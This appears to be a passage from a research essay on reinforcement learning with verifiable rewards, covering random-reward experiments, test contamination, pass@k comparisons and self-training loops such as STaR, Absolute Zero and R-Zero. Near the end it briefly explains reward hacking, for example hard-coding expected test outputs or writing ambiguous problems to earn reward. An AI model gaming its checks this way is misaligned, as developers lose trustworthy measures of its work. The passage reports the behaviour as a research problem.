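Guru also provides rare evidence on domains where answers are easy to check and text is probably scarce. In a zebra puzzle, the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. After practice on all six domains, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4 out of 100 on such puzzles. Three other models that started from the same base, but practised mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1 or less. The trained model also solved puzzles that the base model missed over many attempts, so the gain wasn't only in consistency. In the AIME, by contrast, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one once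 each had 64 attempts.

Training with a verifier produced fast progress on zebra puzzles, as the verification account predicts, but much less on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Guru included such puzzles with exact checks, but the two trained models solved only 3.3% and 7.6% of them. Newer and far larger systems have since solved nearly all of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, so the low scores reflect these two models' starting abilities and how much training they had, rather than a limit of verifiers themselves.

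### From small models to large ones

The most tightly controlled experiments used the smallest models and tasks with no commercial value. Their training text was free of errors and covered a single subject, so a model trained without school problems could not learn about schools from anything else. A large language model that has seen no example of a task has usually still seen the words and objects involved, along with many similar tasks. A complete lack of exposure is probably rare at that scale, except for things like the private procedures companies use to keep their systems running.

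The percentages are also hard to apply to larger corpora. One per cent of the small models' text was about 100 million tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a domain with a share of only 0.1% still has 10 billion, as much as one of the small models was trained on in total. Zhang, Neubig and Yue didn't vary the size of the corpus and the share separately, so we don't know whether a model needs a certain share or a certain amount. The answer matters a great deal for most professions, because their text is a tiny share of the web but still substantial in amount.

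Some evidence suggests that the main pattern holds in larger models. The chess results also appeared in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters, and the results on shortcuts also appeared in a language model with 4 billion. The trials that preceded DeepSeek-R1 fit the pattern too, since a small model specialised in mathematics improved with practice and a general model of the same size did not. But all these models are far smaller than the leading systems, and none of the experiments varied a large model's exposure from zero upwards. Doing so would require repeating its pretraining several times, which is very expensive.

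If the pattern holds, the strong version of the verification account is false for language models. The school problems were easy to check, the check was perfect and practice was plentiful, yet the models without exposure didn't improve. The strong version can't be false for every kind of system, though. Shen and colleagues mention AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned by playing itself, without any human games. Even two players who move at random eventually finish a game of chess, and some of those games have a winner, so the program has something to learn from at the start. A language model that writes at random will practically never produce a correct proof. For language models, Wei's prediction is safe only if "possible to solve" already assumes some pretraining.

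The strong version of the data account fails for a different reason. The text that enabled the models to learn long school problems wasn't enough alone to let them solve those problems, and the models trained on the invented grammar later found shortcuts that weren't in their text. A defender can reply that more text would have closed the gap. The experiments partly support this, since worked solutions of 11 to 14 operations taught that range better than practice did. But someone or something must already be able to write those solutions. A program could write them for arithmetic problems of any length, but in research mathematics, the problems at the edge of competence are increasingly ones that nobody has solved.

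## Experiments that change the reward

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and alter the verifier so that its scores no longer depend on whether an answer is right. Training with these scores still works for one popular family of models, although it should fail if models improve at mathematics because a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. (They are a different team from the one behind DeepSeekMath.) They used GRPO on mathematics problems for 300 steps and varied only what earned a reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

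| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer experiment used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. Even the coin-toss reward, which contains no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

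Other model families responded very differently. OLMo2-7B, whose developers publish its training data, improved substantially only with correct rewards. With random rewards, the Llama models stayed about the same or got worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that need few or no correct answers, and both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. They warn that many conclusions about RLVR rest mainly on experiments with Qwen models.

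The results also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, correct rewards added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while random rewards and wrong rewards each added 10.2. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the cutoff for the models' training text, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### What random rewards strengthen

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned in code. Before this training, it wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers to MATH500 and predicted the output, since it could not run the code. It was right 61% of the time when it did this and 28% of the time when it reasoned only in words. Every reward in the table made the model use code more often at first, and the coin-toss reward eventually raised the share to about 96% of answers. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of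 the gain came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code.

The switch could have been a side effect of the improvement, so the researchers also induced it directly. They made the untrained model begin each answer by saying it would use Python, and its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Switching to code can't explain all of the improvement, though. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding wrong answers still raised the score on MATH500, although rewarding the required box no longer helped.

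Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so without clipping, random rewards would push each token up as often as down. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that, above-average rewards stop pushing it up, but below-average ones still push it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only above-average rewards still affect it, and they push it up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.6 or 0.4, so the two effects roughly cancel. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't cross the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.02. It can cross only the lower one, where random rewards push it back up. Over many rounds, the model becomes more confident in what it was already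 likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, and results varied by chance between runs. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they left the exact mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, they attributed the gains mainly to clipping and added that gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

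These results favour the data account, since the reward affected only how often the model used a method it already had. The researchers conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on many worked solutions that used code. The differences between model families support this conjecture, but outsiders can't confirm it because they can't inspect Qwen's training text.

### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, that Qwen had memorised the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest exactly.

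| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 problems when given only this first part of the question. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were newer, it answered 2% correctly. Random rewards thus helped most on the tests that the model had partly memorised.

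Some of the gain also came from an artificially low starting score. Qwen's base models do much worse when a question is in chat format, which their pretraining had not prepared them for. Without that format, the untrained model scored about as well as it did after training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team that found the effect, describes a meaningless prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH500 score by 19.4% over its score with Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised ones. They argue that if reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat an untrained one that has a few worked examples in its prompt.

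For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, which no model can have memorised. The answers are numbers such as 6490.42220471333. A model almost never matches one exactly, so a pass-or-fail reward would teach it nothing. They instead rewarded closeness. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is essentially

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

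An answer of 100.5 earns a reward of about 0.75 when the correct answer is 100. The reward is therefore continuous, which is one of the conditions on Wei's list, and this made the task learnable in this experiment.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, eventually beating the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on 10-step ones. Performance collapsed when the reward was inverted so that better answers received lower rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but never beat its own best of 16.

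This is good evidence for the verification account. The base model was the same in every run, the problems were new, and only a reward that tracked correctness reliably improved performance. Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH500. That conclusion is harder to accept, because random rewards might have failed on the new problems even if contamination played no part in the MATH500 gains. Long arithmetic leaves little room to change method, so a habit such as writing code might not help much. Wu and colleagues also report that the model typically gave tokens in the 10-step problems a probability of about 0.5, where clipping has no net effect.

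Researchers still dispute whether contamination explains why random rewards can help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) models how they could help without it. The paper reports that its practice problems were probably not in Qwen's training text, but the test problems could still have been. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used strings of random tokens as practice problems and also gave random rewards. A version of OLMo-2 ended with very different accuracy depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen. The paper suggests that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

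The October 2026 survey *Checking the Checkers* lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the base model as competing explanations for the gain. It treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. All three explanations attribute the gain to something the model had before the practice began, but they don't support the data account equally. Qwen's earlier training text explains real progress in mathematics if it taught the model a useful method, but if it contained the test answers, part of the measured progress wasn't real.

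### A reward model in place of a verifier

Many developers would like to train models without answer keys. *Where and What to Reward?*, first posted in May 2026, tests whether mathematics and code need an exact verifier or whether a reward model is enough. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, or ordinary chat. In some runs, a verifier scored the answers. In others, a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the whole answer without access to the correct one. All runs used the same training algorithm.

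The table shows the most informative runs. The last two columns measure open-ended conversation. They give the percentage of requests on which another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to GPT-4's. AlpacaEval also corrects for answer length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–26 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
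| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on competition problems with a verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. On the AIME, the hardest test, training with the verifier did slightly better. When the researchers repeated the runs with a model of 8 billion parameters, however, chat with a reward model reached 15.7% on the AIME and mathematics with a verifier reached 13.5%.

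Conversation scores depended much more on the reward. Under the mathematics verifier, the AlpacaEval score reached 27.2 after five passes through the prompts and only 29.9 after fifteen. A different team trained the same base model with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, and its model scored 30.3. With chat prompts and a reward model, the score was 42.4 after five passes and 61.2 after fifteen, and it was still rising. The prompts mattered too, since training with the same reward model on mathematics problems gave a score of only 34.3. A second judge gave much lower scores but still ranked the chat-trained model above those trained with a verifier, so the ranking doesn't depend on one judge.

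The domains with exact verifiers hardly needed them, and the domain without one improved a great deal. These results don't necessarily contradict the verification account, because a reward model is also a kind of check. This one had learned from a large collection of human preferences, and the researchers suggest that it may be able to recognise correct reasoning to some extent. If so, people had already done much of the checking when they supplied the preferences.

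The experiment also lacks a run with random rewards, a serious omission for a Qwen model, so we can't tell how much of the gain in mathematics even a random reward would have produced. The code scores suggest that answer format mattered a lot. The mathematics run included almost no programming, yet its HumanEval score fell to 7.3% after one pass and then rose above 80%. The researchers attribute this swing mostly to how quickly the model learned the required format. They found very few formatting errors on MATH500 and concluded that reasoning had improved there, although they counted answers that degenerated into repetition as reasoning errors.

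A trial on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gives limited evidence about models outside the Qwen family. Its MATH500 score began at 43.6% and ended between 42.6% and 47.8% in all four runs, with no clear advantage for either kind of reward. Perhaps this model had less mathematical ability for training to bring out. The researchers stopped every run after 60 rounds, and the results from the verifier and the reward model might have diverged with more training. They also limited answers to 3,072 tokens and tested only single exchanges, not long tasks with tools.

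### Does practice add anything new?

If practice mainly brings out what a base model can already do, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Researchers can test this with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. In the invented example below, a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them in 80% of its attempts and never solves the other four.

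| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at around 18 attempts. Researchers usually estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of attempts, c is the number that were correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 correct attempts out of 8, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

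In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing repeatedly when they compared Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by RLVR. On every mathematics test, the trained version led at small k, but the base model overtook it at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. They also report that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that current RLVR makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce but loses some of those solutions, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

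One objection is that a model will guess some answers correctly if it has enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing does not seem to explain the result, though the sample is small.

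Contamination is another worry, because a model that has memorised an answer will probably produce it in at least one of 256 attempts. The tests included MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, both of which Wu and colleagues found Qwen had partly memorised. But they also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, where it completed only 0.37% of problems from the first 60% of the text. The base model's lead on Minerva therefore probably has some other cause.

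The broader claim that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its base has held up less well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites two lines of work against it. The first grades the reasoning as well as the final answer, and finds that RLVR encourages correct reasoning. The second trains models for longer under careful control, as ProRL does by resetting its reference model, and finds that the set of solvable problems can grow. Models can also gain by combining skills. The small model trained on an invented grammar used shortcuts it found during practice to solve problems that its base model had never solved, which is hard to describe as more efficient sampling. The experiments with synthetic word problems showed that such gains depend largely on whether the practice problems are just beyond what the base model can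 do.

Two methods from 2026 suggest that the ceiling depends partly on how developers train models. Cai and colleagues tested five models on MATH500 and two years of the AIME. Ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 points, so it barely changed how many problems the models could solve. Their alternative first gives the model 256 attempts at each problem to find those at or just beyond its limit. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 of these, the first model learns to imitate them, and ordinary reinforcement learning follows. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base model's. This gain from adding a few dozen worked solutions supports the view that text and verifiers work best together, but the headline comparison also changes the choice of practice problems, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

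*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher pass@k than ordinary GRPO without using a stronger model's solutions. The researchers first trained the model briefly to make its wrong answers less likely, removing the question from the input when they updated the weights, and then switched to the usual training. Qwen3-4B averaged 51.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 46.5% for GRPO alone. Reinforcing correct answers in the same way made the model worse. The base model and training problems were the same, so the better result came from using the verifier's scores differently. This supports the verification account, since ordinary RLVR evidently hadn't gained all it could from a verifier.

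The dispute over pass@k can also distract from what counts as progress. A base model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is useful only to somebody who can recognise the correct attempt, which requires a verifier or the time to check many attempts by hand. If training raises the success rate from one in a hundred to four in five, most users will say that the model has learned to solve the problem, even if the base model could already solve it occasionally. Yue and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with verifiers having caused much of the improvement in code and mathematics, but they count against the stronger claim that a verifier lets a model improve without limit.

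### Short runs and frontier training

Most of these experiments trained on far fewer attempts than a leading laboratory would use. Each run in *Where and What to Reward?* had 60 rounds of 1,024 attempts, or about 61,000 in total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had nearly 90 times as many. Its AIME score rose by 62 points, while the best AIME gain in the 4-billion-parameter experiment was 7 points.

The early and late parts of training seem to do different things. In the coin-toss experiments, almost every reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score substantially within the first 50 steps. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code also rose at first, but then fell as the model became better at reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something beyond its old habit of writing code. A run that ends early will mostly measure the early part, where the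 score depends much more on what the model learned from text than on the accuracy of the reward.

A model can also train against an exact verifier for much longer than against a reward model, as DeepSeek found. This is one of the verifier's main advantages, and a short run doesn't show it, so the near tie between reward models and verifiers after 60 rounds is weak evidence about what would happen after thousands.

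The short runs support the data account on a fairly narrow point. Much of the quick gain that researchers credit to RLVR, at least in Qwen models, comes from what the model learned before RLVR began. Models needed correct rewards to improve on new arithmetic problems, and correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME. Both results support the verification account for the gains that come later. How much verification adds at that stage in frontier models is still unknown. Measuring it would take runs as long as DeepSeek's, all from one base model, that compare rewards from an exact verifier, a reward model and a coin toss on problems written after the model's training text ended.

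## How far self-training on checked answers goes

The claim that a verifier gives a model unlimited training data is based on a repeated procedure. Someone supplies problems, the model writes several answers to each, and the verifier checks them. The developer trains the model on the answers that pass, then repeats the process with the improved model. The model can write any number of answers this way, but it won't necessarily keep improving. Several groups have reported scores for each round, which show where the gains slowed.

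### Problems written by people

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the loop with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on it, and used that copy in the next round.

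On the school word problems of GSM8K, the loop raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%, while training GPT-J on the bare answers gave 5.8%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the loop raised accuracy from 36.6% to 68.8%, while training on the bare answers gave 60.0%. But when the researchers left the worked examples out of the training prompts, the loop reached only 60.9% on CommonsenseQA, barely better than training on the bare answers.

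The loop stops improving the model once the model solves no new problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the training set. After 36 rounds on GSM8K, the model was training on only 25% of the problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave it the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint and asked it to write reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning as if it had been written without the hint. Hints raised accuracy to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, but on GSM8K ten more rounds with hints raised it only to 10.7%. With GPT-2, an older and weaker model, the loop failed to start even on simple addition.

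Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried a similar method, ReST-EM, on Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory APPS problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. On MATH, the largest model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, the score rose in the first round and fell in the second. Scores on the training problems kept rising, so the researchers suspect that the models were overfitting, or learning those particular problems instead of a general method.

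They also tested whether more checked answers can replace more rounds. With three times as many solutions per problem but only one round, the largest model scored 40.3% on MATH, 1.6 points less than after three ordinary rounds. That difference is small enough to be partly chance, since in another test the model did slightly worse with 4,000 questions than with 2,000. But tripling the number of checked answers clearly didn't bring a large gain.

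One result favours the verification account. On about 5,000 MATH questions, researchers trained one model on a human solution to each question and another on a single correct solution that the model had written itself. The second model did better. The researchers suggest that model-written solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway, which may make them easier to learn from. For problems a model can already solve, checked synthetic data can therefore be both better and cheaper than human data. But people had written all the problems, as well as the answers and tests used for checking.

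### Problems written by the model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human problems from the practice stage. Their system consists of one language model and a computer that runs Python. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. For example, the program might reverse a list, with the input 1, 2, 3 and the output 3, 2, 1. Each such triplet can become one of three kinds of problem:

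- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that produces the given output;
- write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs.

The computer can check all three exactly without a human answer key. The researchers started the loop with a single program that returns its input unchanged, though they note that the program wasn't necessary.

The same model then tries to solve the problems. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the reward for having written the problem is

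r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for writing a problem that it solves once in eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always or never solves. This pushes it to write problems that it finds hard but can solve. The table gives the average of its coding and mathematics scores on standard tests that it didn't practise on.

| Starting model | Before | After |
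|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems it generated itself did slightly better overall than comparable models trained on human-written problems. The best of those models, trained on 57,000 problems, scored 48.6. In mathematics alone, the self-trained model scored 39.1, while a model trained on 484,000 human-selected problems scored 45.8.

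"Zero data" describes only the practice stage, because every starting model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which had extra training on code, began 3.6 points behind the general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Llama gained least, and the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps on tasks like those it practised, while the larger ones kept improving. As in the chess experiments, what a model had learned before practice affected how much it gained from the same verifier. Some of the gain in mathematics may not come from the checks, because Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, and the main comparisons don't include a run with them.

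*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went further and also removed the exact check. It uses two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. Without any outside source for the correct answer, the system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct and trains the Solver to give it. The project page gives scores for each round. The overall averages in the table include general reasoning tests as well as mathematics.

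| Round | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, overall | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.58 | 27.10 | 49.18 | 34.49 |
| 1 | 48.06 | 34.27 | 53.39 | 37.93 |
| 2 | 48.44 | 34.92 | 53.84 | 38.45 |
| 3 | 49.07 | 34.64 | 54.69 | 38.73 |

The first round produced 84% of the smaller model's gain in mathematics and 76% of the larger model's. The smaller model's overall average fell slightly in the third round.

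Researchers have since extended the idea to other kinds of task. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains a model to use software tools on tasks that another copy of it invents, and reports a 92.5% relative improvement over the base model. A relative figure can make a gain from a low starting score look large (a rise from 20% to 38.5% would be a 92.5% improvement), but the trained model also did better than models trained on human-labelled examples.

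*J-Zero* (2026) has the strongest evidence against an early plateau. It reports improvement through at least ten rounds, whereas the comparison methods got worse after two. It adds a third model, a judge, which learns from pairs of answers where the researchers assume in advance which one is better. For instance, the judge learns to prefer an answer that the Solver assembled from smaller steps to one that it wrote in a single pass. *J-Zero* beat the other methods by an average of 4.2 points on checkable tasks and 8.0 points on tasks without an exact check. Early plateaus therefore seem to depend partly on how developers design the training loop, and self-training isn't confined to domains with a verifier.

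### Human patches and running code

In software engineering, exact checks can be slow to run or hard to set up. DeepSeek applied little reinforcement learning to software repair because the tests took too long. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) add in *SWE-RL* that many real projects have no ready-made environment for running the code. They instead checked the model's repairs against human ones.

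The researchers collected public records of changes to 4.6 million GitHub projects, filtered them down to about 11 million changes that the projects had accepted, and selected fixes for reported bugs from these. During training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct received a bug report and the relevant files and wrote a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch scored −1 if it was badly formatted and otherwise between 0 and 1, depending on how similar it was to the patch a person had written.

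A standard Python tool computes the score by dividing twice the number of matching characters by the total length of the two texts. Suppose the human fix contains the line "if n >= limit:" and the model writes "if n > limit:". The lines have 14 and 13 characters, of which 13 match, so the score is 26/27, or about 0.96. The model's version may still contain the bug, while a correct fix written differently could score much lower.

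Even with this crude reward, the model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, though that figure depended on a lot of computation at test time. The model wrote 500 patches for each problem, and the system chose which one to submit by running up to 30 tests that reproduced the reported bug. The final result therefore relied on running code, which the training reward did not involve.

Wei and colleagues also trained a copy of the same Llama model to imitate synthetic solutions based on the same GitHub changes, along with other examples. This copy did worse on SWE-bench than the model trained by reinforcement learning. Its average score across five other kinds of task, including mathematics, also fell, while the reinforcement-learning model improved on all five. Human patches were apparently more useful for scoring the model's attempts than for producing examples to copy. This supports the verification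 account, although the verifier could not have been built without the patches.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) provides software tasks with environments in which the code can run, and uses synthetic data to create more of them. Its system solved 51% of SWE-bench Verified. It did best when it selected patches using both test results and a trained verifier that assesses code without running it, which suggests that tests alone missed some differences between good and bad patches. The system's ten-point lead over SWE-RL doesn't show that running code gives a better training reward, because the two projects also used different models and training methods.

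### Ordinary text as a verifier

If a human-written patch can be used to check a model's answer, perhaps any human text can. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at Tencent tried this in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, using an approach similar to Morris's proposal to apply reinforcement learning to the text of the internet. They hid a sentence in a document and had the model reason about the hidden sentence before predicting it. A second language model then judged whether the prediction meant the same as the real text, and the reward was 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The documents included encyclopedia articles, research papers and online discussions.

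After preliminary training in following instructions, Qwen3-4B solved 20.6% of the 2024 AIME. Practice on hidden sentences raised this to 27.2%, close to the 27.6% from ordinary RLVR. Using both methods in sequence gave 29.9%. Scores also rose from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, and improved on broad tests that include law, economics and health.

The mathematics results come partly from curated questions and answers that the researchers added to the documents. The model trained with both kinds of practice also had more training than the one trained with only RLVR. The main results don't include a model trained on the same documents by ordinary next-token prediction with the same computing power, so they can't show how much the reward added.

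Checking a predicted sentence against the original text also measures agreement with the author rather than correctness. A sensible prediction can get no reward because the author wrote something else, while a prediction that repeats the author's mistake is rewarded. Still, if the method works well at larger scale, a domain with plentiful text would also have plentiful checks, and the verification-cost and data-abundance explanations would predict progress in the same domains.

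### What people still supply

All these loops begin with a model pretrained on human text, but they differ in how much other human work they use.

| Loop | Source of problems | What decides whether an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| *STaR* | People | Human answer key |
| ReST-EM | People | Human answer key or tests |
| *Absolute Zero* | The model | Running the program |
| *R-Zero* | The model | The model's most common answer |
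| *SWE-RL* | Bug reports on GitHub | Similarity to a human patch |
| *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* | Human documents, with a sentence hidden | The hidden sentence, as interpreted by a model |

Only *Absolute Zero* needs no human-written problems or answers during practice and still has an exact check. This is possible because running a Python program gives the correct output. Most subjects have no equivalent. A model can invent a medical case, but a computer can't run the case to find the right diagnosis.

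### Where the loops run short

A verifier allows an unlimited number of checked answers, but more answers help only if the model learns something new from them. That depends first on the supply of suitable problems. Singh and colleagues had a correct model-written solution for only about 5,000 of their 7,500 MATH problems, so about a third of the problems contributed nothing. The easiest problems had more correct solutions than the researchers wanted to use.

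A model that writes its own problems can produce an unlimited number of them, but only of the kinds its verifier can check. *Absolute Zero* excludes programs whose output varies from run to run or that use certain system functions, so its model can't practise much of what professional programmers do. The reward for writing problems also measures difficulty rather than usefulness. Predicting the result of a long, tedious calculation may be hard without teaching the model much. Training the model to write better problems, rather than only to solve them, raised its average score by just 1.4 points.

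Some later methods have therefore brought human material back. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger human examples and selects problems of medium difficulty from both human and synthetic collections. It also describes SPICE, which bases its problems and answers on passages from a large document collection. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, says that earlier methods of this kind often do badly on open-ended factual questions, partly because they lack diverse data.

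The problems also tend to become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways a collection can look more varied than it is. A loop may require variety only within each round, so the model returns to the same types of problem in later rounds. Or it may count problems as different because their wording differs, even if they need the same reasoning, as when a question about two trains becomes one about two boats. In *Absolute Zero*, showing the model its own earlier problems and asking for something different raised the average score by 3 points.

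The solutions can also lose variety. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that links the levelling-off of reinforcement learning to a collapse in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible continuations. If a model always tries the same approach, the verifier has little to choose between. This loss isn't inevitable, at least in short loops. PaLM 2 trained with ReST-EM had higher pass@k than the base model at every k Singh and colleagues tested, whereas Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook many of their trained models as k increased. Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model in each round of training, which may have helped to preserve variety.

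### Wrong answers that pass

Errors in the check matter more when correct attempts are rare, so a loop that keeps moving on to harder problems needs an increasingly accurate verifier. Even an answer key can pass bad reasoning, since random guessing gets a five-option multiple-choice question right 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues made their model's attempts more varied, it reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and training on these made it worse. In arithmetic, the written steps eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Singh and colleagues decided against giving their model the correct answer as a hint, which had helped STaR past its plateau, because in early trials the hint produced many more solutions with the right answer and wrong reasoning.

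R-Zero's majority vote is much less accurate than an answer key. VentureBeat reports that 79% of the answers it accepted in the first round were correct, and that this share fell as the Challenger wrote harder problems. The Solver was therefore learning from a growing share of wrong answers, which may be one reason later rounds added so little.

Reward hacking is a related problem, in which a model learns to earn rewards in a way the developers didn't intend. For example, if a model can see all the tests for a program, it can write a list of the expected outputs instead of a general method. *Absolute Zero* guards against this by showing the model only half the examples and testing its program on the rest.

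The part of the loop that writes problems can also be vulnerable. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites a study that attributes the plateau of long self-play runs to a problem generator that hacks its reward. This could happen when nothing outside the models checks the problems. If a generator is rewarded for questions that the Solver gets right only some of the time, an ambiguous question may bring the same reward as a difficult one.

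A strict check can also reject correct work, as many of the tests that OpenAI audited in SWE-bench Verified did. In a training loop, such tests would waste correct attempts and teach the model to avoid valid solutions. Nobody seems to have measured how much accepting wrong work or rejecting correct work slows large-scale training on software, although laboratories presumably have the data.

### The cost of a useful attempt

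Generating attempts takes compute even when checking them takes none and makes no errors. One round of ReST-EM on MATH required 240,000 solutions. With about 5,000 solvable problems and a limit of ten solutions each, at most 50,000 of these, or about one in five, went into the training set. Singh and colleagues considered this a small amount of compute compared with pretraining, which is probably true for short mathematical solutions.

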